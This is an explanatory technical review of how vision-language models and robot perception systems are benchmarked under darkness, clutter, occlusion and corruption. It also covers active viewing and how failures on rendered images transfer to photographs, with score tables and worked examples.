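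Repeated pictures of one object also add less information than pictures of different objects. Suppose a test has 29 mugs with ten pictures each, and the results for pictures of the same mug have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 290 pictures count as about 53 independent ones. Adding mugs would help much more than adding pictures of the same mugs.

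### RoboStressBench's scores

RoboStressBench is large enough that most of these problems are minor. Wu and colleagues selected 2,927 of its 7,183 examples from existing datasets, made 2,596 by editing, and collected 1,660 from the web and their own cameras. The examples are divided into five tasks. In target grounding (3,411 examples), the model must locate a named thing, and in placement grounding (949), it must point to a suitable place to put something. The other three tasks are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations (1,369), the state of objects (633) and what a robot should do next (821).

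The table gives percentage scores for all 16 VLMs. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. "A3B" means the model uses about 3 billion of them at a time.

| Model | Target | Placement | Spatial | State | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 31.9 | 34.1 | 65.2 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36.2 | 45.3 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 49.7 |
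| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 41.1 | 39.4 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 99.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37.1 | 39.4 | 72.6 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.8 | 45.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9 | 57.2 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 42.5 | 50.3 | 79.0 | 62.9 | 92.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 45.0 | 54.7 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 39.7 | 52.1 | 78.1 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 55.8 |
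| InternVL3.5 4B | 13.6 | 32.5 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 12.8 | 33.9 | 67.9 | 41.5 | 50.3 | 32.9 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 9.2 | 29.5 | 67.6 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 29.9 |
| Molmo2 4B | 12.8 | 36.7 | 62.9 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Molmo2 8B | 18.1 | 36.5 | 63.6 | 39.2 | 54.3 | 35.2 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 33.2 | 47.0 | 70.0 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.5 | 54.6 | 80.3 | 38.9 | 57.0 | 46.2 |

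The best VLM that Wu and colleagues tested on visually degraded evidence scored 58.1%. They conclude that VLMs still struggle with such evidence, but the table doesn't support this by itself, because it has no scores for the same questions on clean pictures. A model might get 58% on these tasks even with clean pictures.

Larger models generally did better within the Qwen families, but the largest InternVL model did worse than the smallest. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B answered 99.8% of the planning questions correctly, compared with 64.2% for the 8B version. Better vision is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the larger model was worse at placement. Its training data may have included similar questions, or it may have learned a pattern in the answer options.

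The scores by condition are harder to interpret. The next table lists all 16 types for three models, sorted from the best model's lowest score to its highest.

| Type | Examples | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | GPT-5.5 | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked layout | 865 | 27.1 | 21.8 | 12.4 |
| Non-rigid deformation | 579 | 38.0 | 26.9 | 8.6 |
| Specular confusion | 495 | 45.3 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| Cluttered layout | 1,658 | 45.8 | 33.1 | 24.3 |
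| Global underexposure | 521 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 37.8 |
| Extreme viewpoint | 212 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| Small scale | 496 | 56.7 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Local underexposure | 319 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 37.0 |
| Transparent | 575 | 60.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Global overexposure | 364 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Complex texture | 551 | 64.6 | 58.8 | 26.5 |
| Dark absorptive | 711 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 43.6 |
| Low-contrast blend | 761 | 69.0 | 58.3 | 45.1 |
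| Occlusion | 1,205 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| Local overexposure | 575 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| Truncated out-of-frame | 665 | 73.2 | 62.8 | 54.3 |

The differences between types in this table more likely reflect different mixtures of tasks than a ranking of difficulty. If the table did rank difficulty, hiding or cropping an object would do less harm than almost anything else, which is hard to believe. Suppose a model gets 80% on spatial questions and 40% on grounding under every condition. It will score 70% on a type that is three-quarters spatial questions and 50% on one that is three-quarters grounding, even though neither condition lowered its accuracy on either task.

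InternVL's scores suggest that this happened. It is very bad at drawing boxes, so a type with many box tasks will lower its score. Its 13.6% for transparent objects, where Qwen3.5 reached 60.7%, probably reflects how many of those examples needed a box and may have little to do with transparency.

Wu and colleagues found that geometry problems mainly affect locating objects and judging their positions. This finding is better supported because they compared the conditions within each task. Planning scores did not follow the same pattern. But the geometry pictures also differ from the others in the scenes and objects they show.

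### Boxes that must overlap by 95%

Box answers counted as correct in the main table only if their intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.95. In the example camera's image, the mug at one metre has a box 44 pixels wide, so a predicted box of the right size can be off sideways by only about one pixel. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it could be off by nearly 15 pixels.

At four metres, the allowed error is about a quarter of a pixel. The models gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, where one step is 0.64 pixels in a 640-pixel image, so an answer off by a single step would fail. People don't draw boxes that precisely either. Wu and colleagues list the results for both pass marks in an appendix.

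| Model | Points correct | Boxes correct at 0.5 | Boxes correct at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 50.1% | 80.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 58.9% | 82.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 63.3% | 83.3% | 34.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 37.1% | 27.6% | 0.5% |
| Molmo2 8B | 49.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 58.3% | 60.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 80.3% | 15.0% |

The smallest Qwen model beats GPT-5.5 by a wide margin at a box threshold of 0.95, but the two are level at 0.5. The main table's grounding scores average the point results and the 0.95 box results, which puts Qwen3.5 35B-A3B about eight points ahead of GPT-5.5 over all the grounding tasks. Using the 0.5 box results instead gives both models about 70%. Either model would work well for a robot that needs to know which of two mugs to reach for, so most of the apparent failure at grounding is a lack of pixel-level precision.

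Wu and colleagues capped every answer at 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may also have lowered some scores. If a provider counts reasoning toward the cap, a model that reasons first can run out of tokens before it answers. GPT-5.5 had the best score of all 16 models on spatial questions and the worst on questions about the state of objects, a pattern that poor vision seems unlikely to explain. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much the cap mattered. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't show how well the company's newest models can see.

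### The paired pictures and the floor effect

The best evidence of a loss comes from a subset of edited pictures. Wu and colleagues compared models' answers to the same question about the original and edited versions of each picture, and they report an average for each family of open models. The relative drops are calculated from their figures.

| Family | Original pictures | Edited pictures | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
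|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 points | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.8 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.1 points | 38% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | 1% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.7 points | 6% |

Qwen3.6 lost the most and still had the highest score on the edited pictures, like model A in the dark.

InternVL3.5 loses little accuracy under difficult conditions because of a floor effect. It got only 10% right on the original images, so it could lose at most ten points. Its near-zero score for bounding boxes suggests that many of the paired questions required a box as the answer. Darkening the image can't lower the score on a question the model already got wrong because its answer was in the wrong format or place.

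Two averages can also be similar even when many answers changed in both directions. Out of 1,000 pairs, InternVL might have lost one of its 100 correct answers and kept the other 99. Or it might have lost 50 and gained 49 others by luck, which would be a severe loss of reliability. A benchmark should therefore report how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. It could also report the loss among only the pictures the model answered correctly before the edit, if there are enough of them.

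The opposite problem occurs at the top of the scale. If two policies both succeed in 98% of easy tasks, mild dimming may barely lower either score, and the test can't show which policy could tolerate more dimming.

The Qwen models' drop of 15 to 24 points is far too large to be a ceiling effect or chance errors on a few questions. But the test doesn't control for traces left by the editing, so they may account for some of the drop. The figure also combines all the edited conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from darkness, clutter or glass.

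### Repairing the picture first

Wu and colleagues designed StressDART to recover some of the loss without retraining the model. Qwen3-VL 4B first uses the picture and the question to name the main difficulty, such as underexposure. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, then tries to correct it, for example by brightening the picture or enlarging a small target. Finally, Qwen3-VL answers the question.

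Giving the model only the repaired picture raised the score from 43.2% to 48.9%, and giving it both versions raised it to 49.0%. The larger 8B model scored 49.7% with no repairs. The editing took about 150 hours of processor time on a data-centre graphics chip, roughly three times as much as testing all 14 open models. A robot that had to decide quickly would do better with the larger model.

Part of the gain may also come from Qwen-Image-Edit reversing its own kind of change, since it was one of the two programs that produced the benchmark's edited examples. Results for the real photographs alone would settle this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one by altering something important. For example, an editor used to brighten a dark shelf can add a mug that was not there, which a model relying on the edited picture will then report.

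### Corruptions that hurt VLMs most

Saxena and colleagues' benchmark includes scores on unaltered pictures, which RoboStressBench's main table lacks. They altered the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench tests general understanding of pictures, while MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions on subjects from art to pharmacy. They applied 49 kinds of change, 42 at three severities and seven that are either on or off, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

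Most of the corruptions did little damage. On MMBench, the nine models scored 85% to 91% on clean pictures, and the corruptions removed an average of only 3.5% to 7.7% of the visual gain. Between 4% and 10% of the settings cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The table shows the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two families.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low, middle, high | InternVL3.5: low, middle, high |
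|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Upsampling, a change of resolution, lowered MMBench scores more than any other setting for every model, by up to 34 points. InternVL was much more sensitive than Qwen to noise and pixelation, so the same dim room could affect robots differently depending on which model they use. These losses are also more informative than InternVL's flat result on RoboStressBench, because InternVL started from a high score on MMBench.

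Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, did the most harm at its mildest setting. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how bad a picture looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. That is a fair reading of these scores, but nobody has put glass blur and JPEG compression on a common scale, so "low" for one need not be milder than "high" for the other. A scale on which more blur causes less loss may also change more than one property of the picture at once. In either case, averaging over severity labels will give misleading benchmark results.

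Mirroring a picture lowered scores by 6.9 points on average, and turning it upside down lowered them by 10.3. The questions and expected answers stayed the same, but a mug that was left of the kettle is on its right in a mirror image, and printed words become hard to read. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be correct for the new picture. For the strongest upsampling, which removed about two-thirds of the visual gain, testing people on the same images would show how much evidence was left.

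The share of visual gain lost can be misleading when pictures add little to a model's score. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL 4B scored only 7.1 points higher with pictures than without them. Corrupted pictures raised its score by about half a point over clean ones, but because that change is divided by the small visual gain, the share lost was −6.8%, which makes the change look large.

Reasoning raised scores on clean images but gave almost no advantage under the worst corruption, because it depended on details that the corruption removed. On clean images from MMMU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-VL 8B that reasons before answering scored 50.0%, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version. Under the worst corruption, the reasoning version lost 23 points and the ordinary version lost 9, which left both at about 26% or 27%.

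### Outlines and surface patterns

Saxena and colleagues suspect that stretching and resampling do so much harm because they disturb the local patterns inside each image patch, which noise and compression leave mostly intact. Experiments on shape also support this explanation.

dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes a study, published in iScience in September 2026, in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 neural networks. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some kept only a surface pattern such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which removed the usual outline. People did better than the networks whenever the outline was the only clue, and no network matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

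In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines with small crosses. People still recognised a cat or a butterfly, while most of the networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". The pictures do contain a grid of crosses, so this test partly measures whether a network relies more on pattern or on shape. The silhouettes are stronger evidence because they contain no competing pattern. Networks trained on both images and text were generally closer to people, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue. He told reporters that current vision models are not fully human-like despite being trained on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people, according to ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026).

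*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in PLOS ONE in May 2026, reports a similar gap. Its pictures showed objects with the surface pattern of something else, as if a mug had the skin of an orange. When only the outer contour showed the shape, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials. Five leading networks did so in 35% on average, and named the surface pattern in another 27%. The comparison isn't exact, because people were told to judge either shape or pattern, while the networks gave their most likely answers. But even if either answer counts as correct for the networks, their average is about 62%, well below 87%.

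A mug against a bright window or in fog is close to a silhouette. People can recognize objects in such pictures, so the pictures contain enough information, and models' errors on them should be classed as failures caused by unfamiliar appearance. Different training might reduce these errors. It is less certain whether VLMs that can reason about a picture share the weakness to the same extent.

### A detector for household competitions

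Small detectors need their own tests, since many robots rely on them. In *YCB@Home*, Ojalvo, Duarte and colleagues trained one called YOLO11 for RoboCup@Home, a household-robot contest in which teams learn what the objects are only days beforehand. They rendered 20,000 pictures of 78 household items in four settings: a laboratory, a home, an office and a warehouse. Each scene held 5 to 15 randomly arranged objects, and 14 of the 22 camera positions lay along the path of a robot approaching the table.

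On a separate set of hand-labelled images, the detector reached a mean average precision of 75.3 out of 100 at the 0.5 pass mark. Its recall was 73.7%, so it missed about one object in four, and its precision was 78.7%, so about one detection in five was wrong. In one example, it drew an accurate box around a yellow bowl but labelled it a softball.

These figures are useful for someone building a competition robot, but they do not measure a loss, because light, viewpoint and occlusion all varied together in the training pictures and there are no separate scores for easy and hard scenes. Ojalvo and colleagues base their claim that the detector did well in clutter on example pictures. They also found that it did noticeably worse on YCB-Video, an older set of images of similar objects, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the datasets. Sorting the hand-labelled images by what fraction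 of each object is hidden and how wide it is in pixels would let the same test measure how recognition degrades.

### What a robot's success rate includes

A robot's success rate can miss recognition errors. In one RoboLab task, a policy had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It did, then added an orange, and the attempt still counted as a success. NVIDIA's software therefore logs every time the robot grasps the wrong object, drops something or hits something with its gripper, and gives partial credit for completed steps. Under poor lighting, a rise in wrong-object grasps would suggest a recognition problem, while a rise in drops would suggest a grip problem.

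The choice of tasks can matter as much as the scoring rule. RoboDojo's simulated benchmark has 42 tasks. Some require precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, while others depend more on general knowledge than on dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly topped the leaderboard, ahead of models built specially for robots. It did very well on the knowledge tasks but struggled with the precise ones, while the best specialised models showed the opposite pattern.

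A small change in the mix of tasks can reverse such a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model succeeds in 20% of attempts at precise tasks and 80% of attempts at knowledge tasks, while another succeeds in 60% and 35%. With 20 precise tasks and 22 knowledge tasks, the first model wins by 51% to 47%. If three of the knowledge tasks are replaced with precise ones, the second wins by 49% to 47%. More trials would not help, because they would only make each benchmark's average more exact.

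RoboDojo has since given agent-based systems such as Astra a separate simulation leaderboard from VLAs and models that predict what a scene will look like next. This makes comparisons within each leaderboard fairer, but the rank of a specialised model that is good at precise work will still depend on how many tasks involve tubes and racks. Similarly, if most of the dark scenes in a benchmark of degrading conditions require exact grasps and most of the cluttered ones require only pointing, darkness will appear to be the worse problem even for a robot that sees equally well in both.

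## Can a robot recover by moving, or by moving things?

A robot that can't identify a partly hidden object can step sideways, come closer or push the obstacle away, so a score on fixed pictures may understate what it can do. The score may also overstate it, because test pictures often show enough to answer the question, while a robot has to notice that its view is inadequate and find a better one. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in simulated rooms. GPT-5 identified 33% of partly hidden objects from its starting view and 47% when it could move around, but 86% when given pictures taken along a good route.

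### The loop, with an example

In active viewing, the robot repeatedly estimates how uncertain it is, predicts how much each possible view would reduce that uncertainty, moves to the best one, combines the new picture with the earlier ones, and decides whether to stop.

Suppose a robot sees a white cylinder with its right side hidden behind a cereal box. From the robot's view, it is equally likely to be a tumbler or a mug with a hidden handle. Moving a little closer would take 3 seconds and let the robot identify the object correctly 60% of the time. Going around the box would take 10 seconds and raise this to 90%. If grasping the wrong object wastes 60 seconds, the expected time lost with each choice is the travel time plus 60 seconds times the chance of an error.

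| Choice | Travel time | Chance of an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp now | 0 s | 50% | 30 s |
| Roll closer | 3 s | 40% | 27 s |
| Go round the box | 10 s | 10% | 16 s |

The robot goes round the box and sees what looks like a handle. It would see this 90% of the time if the object were a mug and 10% of the time if it were a tumbler, so the odds change from even to nine to one in favour of a mug. The remaining risk of a wrong grasp adds 6 seconds on average, so even a perfect extra view isn't worth another 10 seconds, and the robot should stop looking. If a wrong grasp could smash a glass and add ten minutes, the same risk would add 60 seconds on average, and another look might be worthwhile.

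If the next picture also seemed to show a handle, multiplying the odds again would give 81 to 1. That is correct only if errors in the two pictures are independent. Pictures taken from nearly the same place share the same shadows and reflections, so the robot could become much more confident from little new evidence.

### Noticing that a view is inadequate

If a robot is confident in a wrong answer, nothing prompts it to look again. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs on spatial questions about simulated rooms where one object blocked the view of another. As less of the blocked object remained visible, the models became only slightly and inconsistently more likely to answer that they could not tell.

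In other scenes, the camera's position could make the smaller of two objects look larger. When asked to pick the most informative of five views, the stronger models often could, but they did much worse when they first had to decide whether they needed another view. A structured prompt helped with unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on answerable ones. Supplying a better view helped more than adding distance measurements to the misleading picture.

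### Partly hidden objects in ESI-Bench

The partial-occlusion tasks in ESI-Bench use targets that are easy to confuse with something else when partly hidden, such as a golf club and an umbrella. A program places the target on a table with a plausible occluder at one corner of its bounding box. The occluder is 1.1 times the target's size in each dimension. The camera starts level with the target's centre, 15 degrees off the line through the two objects, so that part of the target shows but not enough to identify it with certainty.

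The model can then move, turn and handle objects for up to 30 steps before it answers. Hong and colleagues compared this with three kinds of passive viewing.

| Viewer | Starting view only | 30 views from a random route | Own choice of moves | Views from a good route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.6% | 26.3% | 47.4% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.5% | 32.6% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| People | 37.9% | 34.7% | 80.0% | 87.4% |

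Scores from the starting view are low partly because reviewers rejected tasks that could be answered from the first picture, so moving would probably help less with an ordinary sample of partly hidden objects. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 95 tasks, in which case GPT-5's drop with random views amounts to six tasks and could be chance.

The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Both models did about as well as people when given good views, but when they had to choose their own moves, GPT-5's score fell by 39 points and Gemini's by 18, compared with 7 for people. On these tasks, the models' main weakness was therefore finding good views rather than interpreting them.

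Hong and colleagues found that the models often kept moving in the same direction and answered too early with high confidence. People looked from clearly different viewpoints in 72% of attempts, Gemini in 44% and GPT-5 in 39%. Allowing more steps did not solve this. Gemini's accuracy rose quickly up to 15 or 20 steps, levelled off at around 30 and fell slightly beyond 40.

### Choosing a view for the task

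The best view also depends on what the robot is about to do. In the simulated coffee station of Jian and Xu (2026), in *Seeing What Execution Needs*, a robot placing a cup must see whether it lines up with the spout, while a robot grinding coffee must see the hopper and chute. Their selector gives each possible view *v* a score:

*J*(*v*) = (1/|*M*|) · Σ *g*(*v*, *p*) − *λ* · *c*(*v*)

*M* is the set of facts the robot still needs for the task, and |*M*| is the number of those facts. The sum adds up *g*, how much the view is expected to reveal about each missing fact *p*. The cost of the view is *c*, weighted by *λ*.

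Suppose three facts are missing and *λ* is 0.5. A side view that reveals two of them and has a penalty of 0.3 scores 2/3 − 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.52. A front view that reveals one and has a penalty of 0.1 scores 0.28, so the robot takes the side view. It then takes the facts it has learned off the list of missing facts, which lowers the score of similar views. The robot puts facts back on the list when an action may have changed them, and uses this to decide when to look again.

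Choosing five of twelve views this way succeeded in 98.8% of cases, compared with 11.1% for five random views. With only one view to choose at the start, success fell to 19.0%. Seven VLMs that saw all twelve pictures and picked three succeeded in 26% to 43% of cases.

This comparison favours the selector, which had a list of the parts each view shows and rules for which parts each command needs. When Jian and Xu replaced the list with predictions from the pictures, success stayed above 98%, so the pictures contain that information. Because the selector still had the rules, the result shows how much it helps to know what to look for, but not whether a robot could work that out in an unfamiliar kitchen.

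### What makes view planning hard

In *ObjView-Bench*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied view planning for reconstructing an object's shape. Reconstruction usually requires more views than naming the object, but many of the difficulties are the same. Some surfaces can't be seen from any position outside the object, and others can be seen from only a few directions. If a mug is 8 cm wide and 10 cm deep inside, a distant camera can see the centre of its base only from within about 22 degrees of straight above, which is 4% of all directions.

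Views also overlap, so a planner needs a small set of views that together cover the object. Pan and colleagues measure how hard an object is to cover by the smallest number of views, out of 128 candidates, that together show everything visible from all 128. For real robots, walls, obstacles and the arm's reach rule out many viewing positions.

With up to 30 views and no limits on position, random views visited along a short route revealed 99.7% of the visible surface. The best learned planner revealed 99.5%, but its path was about 60% longer and planning took 3 to 5 seconds instead of less than 0.1. Random views probably worked better here than in ESI-Bench because the camera always faced the object and software merged every picture into one shape, whereas a VLM with 30 pictures of a room has to find the useful ones itself.

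Deciding when to stop is also difficult. For planners without their own stopping rule, Pan and colleagues end the search when three consecutive views each add less than 1% to the recorded surface. A camera circling below the rim of a mug could meet this rule without seeing inside.

### New views without moving

A robot with depth cameras can sometimes get a new view without moving. *Learning to See and Act* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the cameras' measurements into a cloud of coloured 3D points, then renders pictures of the cloud from three virtual positions. The system learns to choose positions that differ from one another, reduce its errors and make its predictions more certain. Rewarding certainty alone would be risky, because a model can be certain and wrong.

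After training on tasks with occlusion, the system succeeded in 75.0% of attempts, compared with 73.0% for the best competitor. When trained only on the original tasks and then tested with occlusion, it succeeded in 58.0%, compared with 52.6%. Some of this advantage may come from another change, which gives different tasks their own specialised parts of the network. On 18 standard tasks, replacing the chosen views with fixed ones lowered success modestly, from 86.6% to 83.3%.

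A virtual camera can show only surfaces that a real camera has recorded. If no camera recorded the mug's handle, the point cloud has a gap there. Bai and colleagues also report difficulty with reflective and transparent objects, so a robot may still need a second view of a glass mug from its real camera.

### Pushing the obstacle away

Moving an obstacle can be easier than looking around it. Suppose the mug is one metre from the example camera, with a kettle 16 cm wide directly between them. If the kettle is 30 cm in front of the mug, the camera must move 36 cm sideways to see the whole mug. If the gap is only 10 cm, the camera must move 116 cm. Pushing the kettle 12 cm aside would be enough in either case.

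In *CLARO*, Kim, Bhat and colleagues (2026) let a VLM direct a robot arm that can grasp or push objects. After every action, the model gets a new picture and a record of its earlier steps. In 600 simulated scenes with 15 objects each, it had up to ten grasps and pushes to put a named object in a basket. The last row of the table shows OWG, the best competing system.

| System | Success, at least 40% of target visible | Success, less than 40% visible |
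|---|---|---|
| CLARO | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| CLARO without pushing | 77.4% | 60.0% |
| CLARO without memory | 71.2% | 52.9% |
| OWG | 83.3% | 76.3% |

Kim and colleagues divided the scenes at 40% visibility because of an earlier trial with a program that simply tried to grasp the visible part of the target. It succeeded less than 5% of the time once 60% of the target was hidden (a severity of 0.6). The program could not plan or clear anything, so that figure mainly measures how hard it is to grasp a covered object. Removing the push tool is a better test of the value of pushing, and it showed that pushing added 12 points in the easier scenes and 29 in the harder ones.

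On a real arm, CLARO succeeded in 97.5% of attempts in light clutter and 80.0% in heavy clutter, while the next best system succeeded in 70.0% and 50.0%. Of 51 errors that contributed to CLARO's failures, 41 came from grasping or pushing and 10 from faulty outlines of objects. Some pushes hid more of the scene. CLARO's camera was fixed, so these tests don't show when a robot should clear an obstacle and when it should move its camera to see around it.

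### What movement can cure

| Condition | Does moving the camera help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Usually, if the robot can reach a clear line of sight | Move the obstacle |
| Distance | Yes, by coming closer | Zoom in optically |
| Cropping | Yes, by turning or backing away | Use a wider lens |
| Glare | Sometimes, because highlights shift as the camera moves | Shade the lens or shorten the exposure |
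| Darkness and sensor noise | Only a little | Turn on a lamp, or stop and use a longer exposure |

In dim light, moving closer to a mug helps mainly because the mug then covers more pixels. It covers 16 times as many at one metre as at four, so averaging those pixels leaves a quarter as much random noise. A robot can get the same reduction by standing still and averaging 16 frames, which takes about half a second at 30 frames per second, but this doesn't reveal finer detail as moving closer does.

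Moving can still help when a room is unevenly lit. In ESI-Bench's task of counting objects in poor light, moving raised people's accuracy from 20% to 62%, but Gemini's only from 12% to 22%. Moving helped the models less with mirrors. GPT-5 distinguished real objects from reflections 68.7% of the time from the starting view and 70.3% when it could move, while people scored about 95% without moving.

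### What a benchmark should record

For each condition and severity, a benchmark of active viewing should report accuracy from the starting view, after the robot's own moves, and from good views. It should also report the number of moves, the distance travelled and the time taken, including planning. CLARO made about 35 model calls per scene in heavy clutter, while OWG made about 6 with the same VLM.

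Taking fewer actions doesn't always mean a robot is more efficient. Without its memory, CLARO averaged 3.8 actions in heavy clutter instead of 4.9, because it often kept examining the scene without acting until the software ended the attempt.

Benchmarks should separately count wrong stops, which are attempts in which the robot commits to a wrong answer when it could still have reached a view that would have corrected it. Suppose two robots each find the right mug in 80 of 100 kitchens. In the other 20, one asks for help and the other picks up the wrong object. Both robots have the same accuracy, but only the second has made 20 potentially harmful mistakes.

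## Do failures found in rendered or altered images also occur in photographs?

Many failures found in rendered or altered images also occur in photographs. Tests on rendered or altered images often show which of several models will do best on photographs, but they are much less reliable for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose.

### What a valid test could predict

Suppose a simulator renders 100 kitchen scenes in bright and dim light, and someone rebuilds and photographs all of them, then runs two models on every picture to detect the mug.

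| Model | Rendered, bright | Rendered, dim | Photographed, bright | Photographed, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 85% | 65% |

The renders rank the models in the same order as the photographs, but they exaggerate the drop. In dim light, A's score falls 20 points in the renders and 10 in the photographs, while B's falls 30 and 20. The table also doesn't show whether the same scenes cause the errors in both. A misses the mug in 40 dim renders and 20 dim photographs, and anywhere from none to all of those 20 scenes could be among the 40.

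A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Someone choosing between models only needs the test to rank them correctly, while an engineer looking for faults needs the individual failures to occur in photographs too. Someone deciding whether a robot can work in a dim kitchen needs to know how much its accuracy will drop there.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes

Leclerc and colleagues checked whether individual failures found with 3DB, their rendering software, would recur in a real room. They used a studio they had a 3D model of, and objects they had scanned or could match to existing 3D models. For each object, they picked five renders that the classifier ResNet-18 got right and five it got wrong. They rebuilt each scene, using a phone app to line up the real object with the render, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the render and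 the photograph or wrong on both.

Half the chosen renders were failures, so their results would have matched those for the photographs about 50% of the time by chance. They matched more often for objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for metallic ones such as the hammer and drill. Scanning doesn't capture how shiny a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so the researchers had to adjust the scanned surfaces by hand. This kind of test would probably work poorly for very shiny objects, such as a polished kettle.

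Even with 85% agreement between renders and photographs, tests on renders can miss many failures. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 renders right, and 85% of its successes and 85% of its failures carry over to photographs. Then 85 of the 100 failures on renders also occur in photographs, but the model also fails on photographs in 135 of the 900 cases where it got the render right. It therefore fails on 220 photographs, and the tests on renders reveal only 85 of those failures. A failure on a render is worth an engineer's attention, but the 10% error rate on renders is less than half the 22% error rate on photographs.

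How hard each object is to recognize also differs between photographs and 3DB's plain renders, which show objects in easy poses on a white background. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on the first eight of the 16 objects in alphabetical order.

| Object | Plain renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% |
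| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |

The averages are close, at 69% for the renders and 66% for the photographs, but a bowl was 66 points harder in renders and a baseball was 34 points easier. Rendering may not have caused these differences, because each row compares one 3D model with photographs of many different objects. The 3D model of the bowl may have had an odd shape. The studio test avoids this problem by comparing a render with a photograph of the same object.

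All of 3DB's results come from one small classifier, so they don't show how often a current VLM's failures would carry over to photographs. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) tested eight VLMs on a narrower task, counting chess pieces. The researchers rebuilt and photographed 80 rendered scenes, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight. For the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1, accuracy at each number of pieces on the renders had a correlation above 0.99 with accuracy on the photographs. The lowest correlation was 0.64, for Gemma 3 12B.

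The renders therefore showed how counting gets harder as pieces are added, at least for the stronger models. But a correlation between eight averages doesn't show whether the same scenes caused the errors in both renders and photographs, and it would be just as high if every score on the photographs were 20 points lower. The test also varied only the number of pieces, not the light or how much of each piece was hidden.

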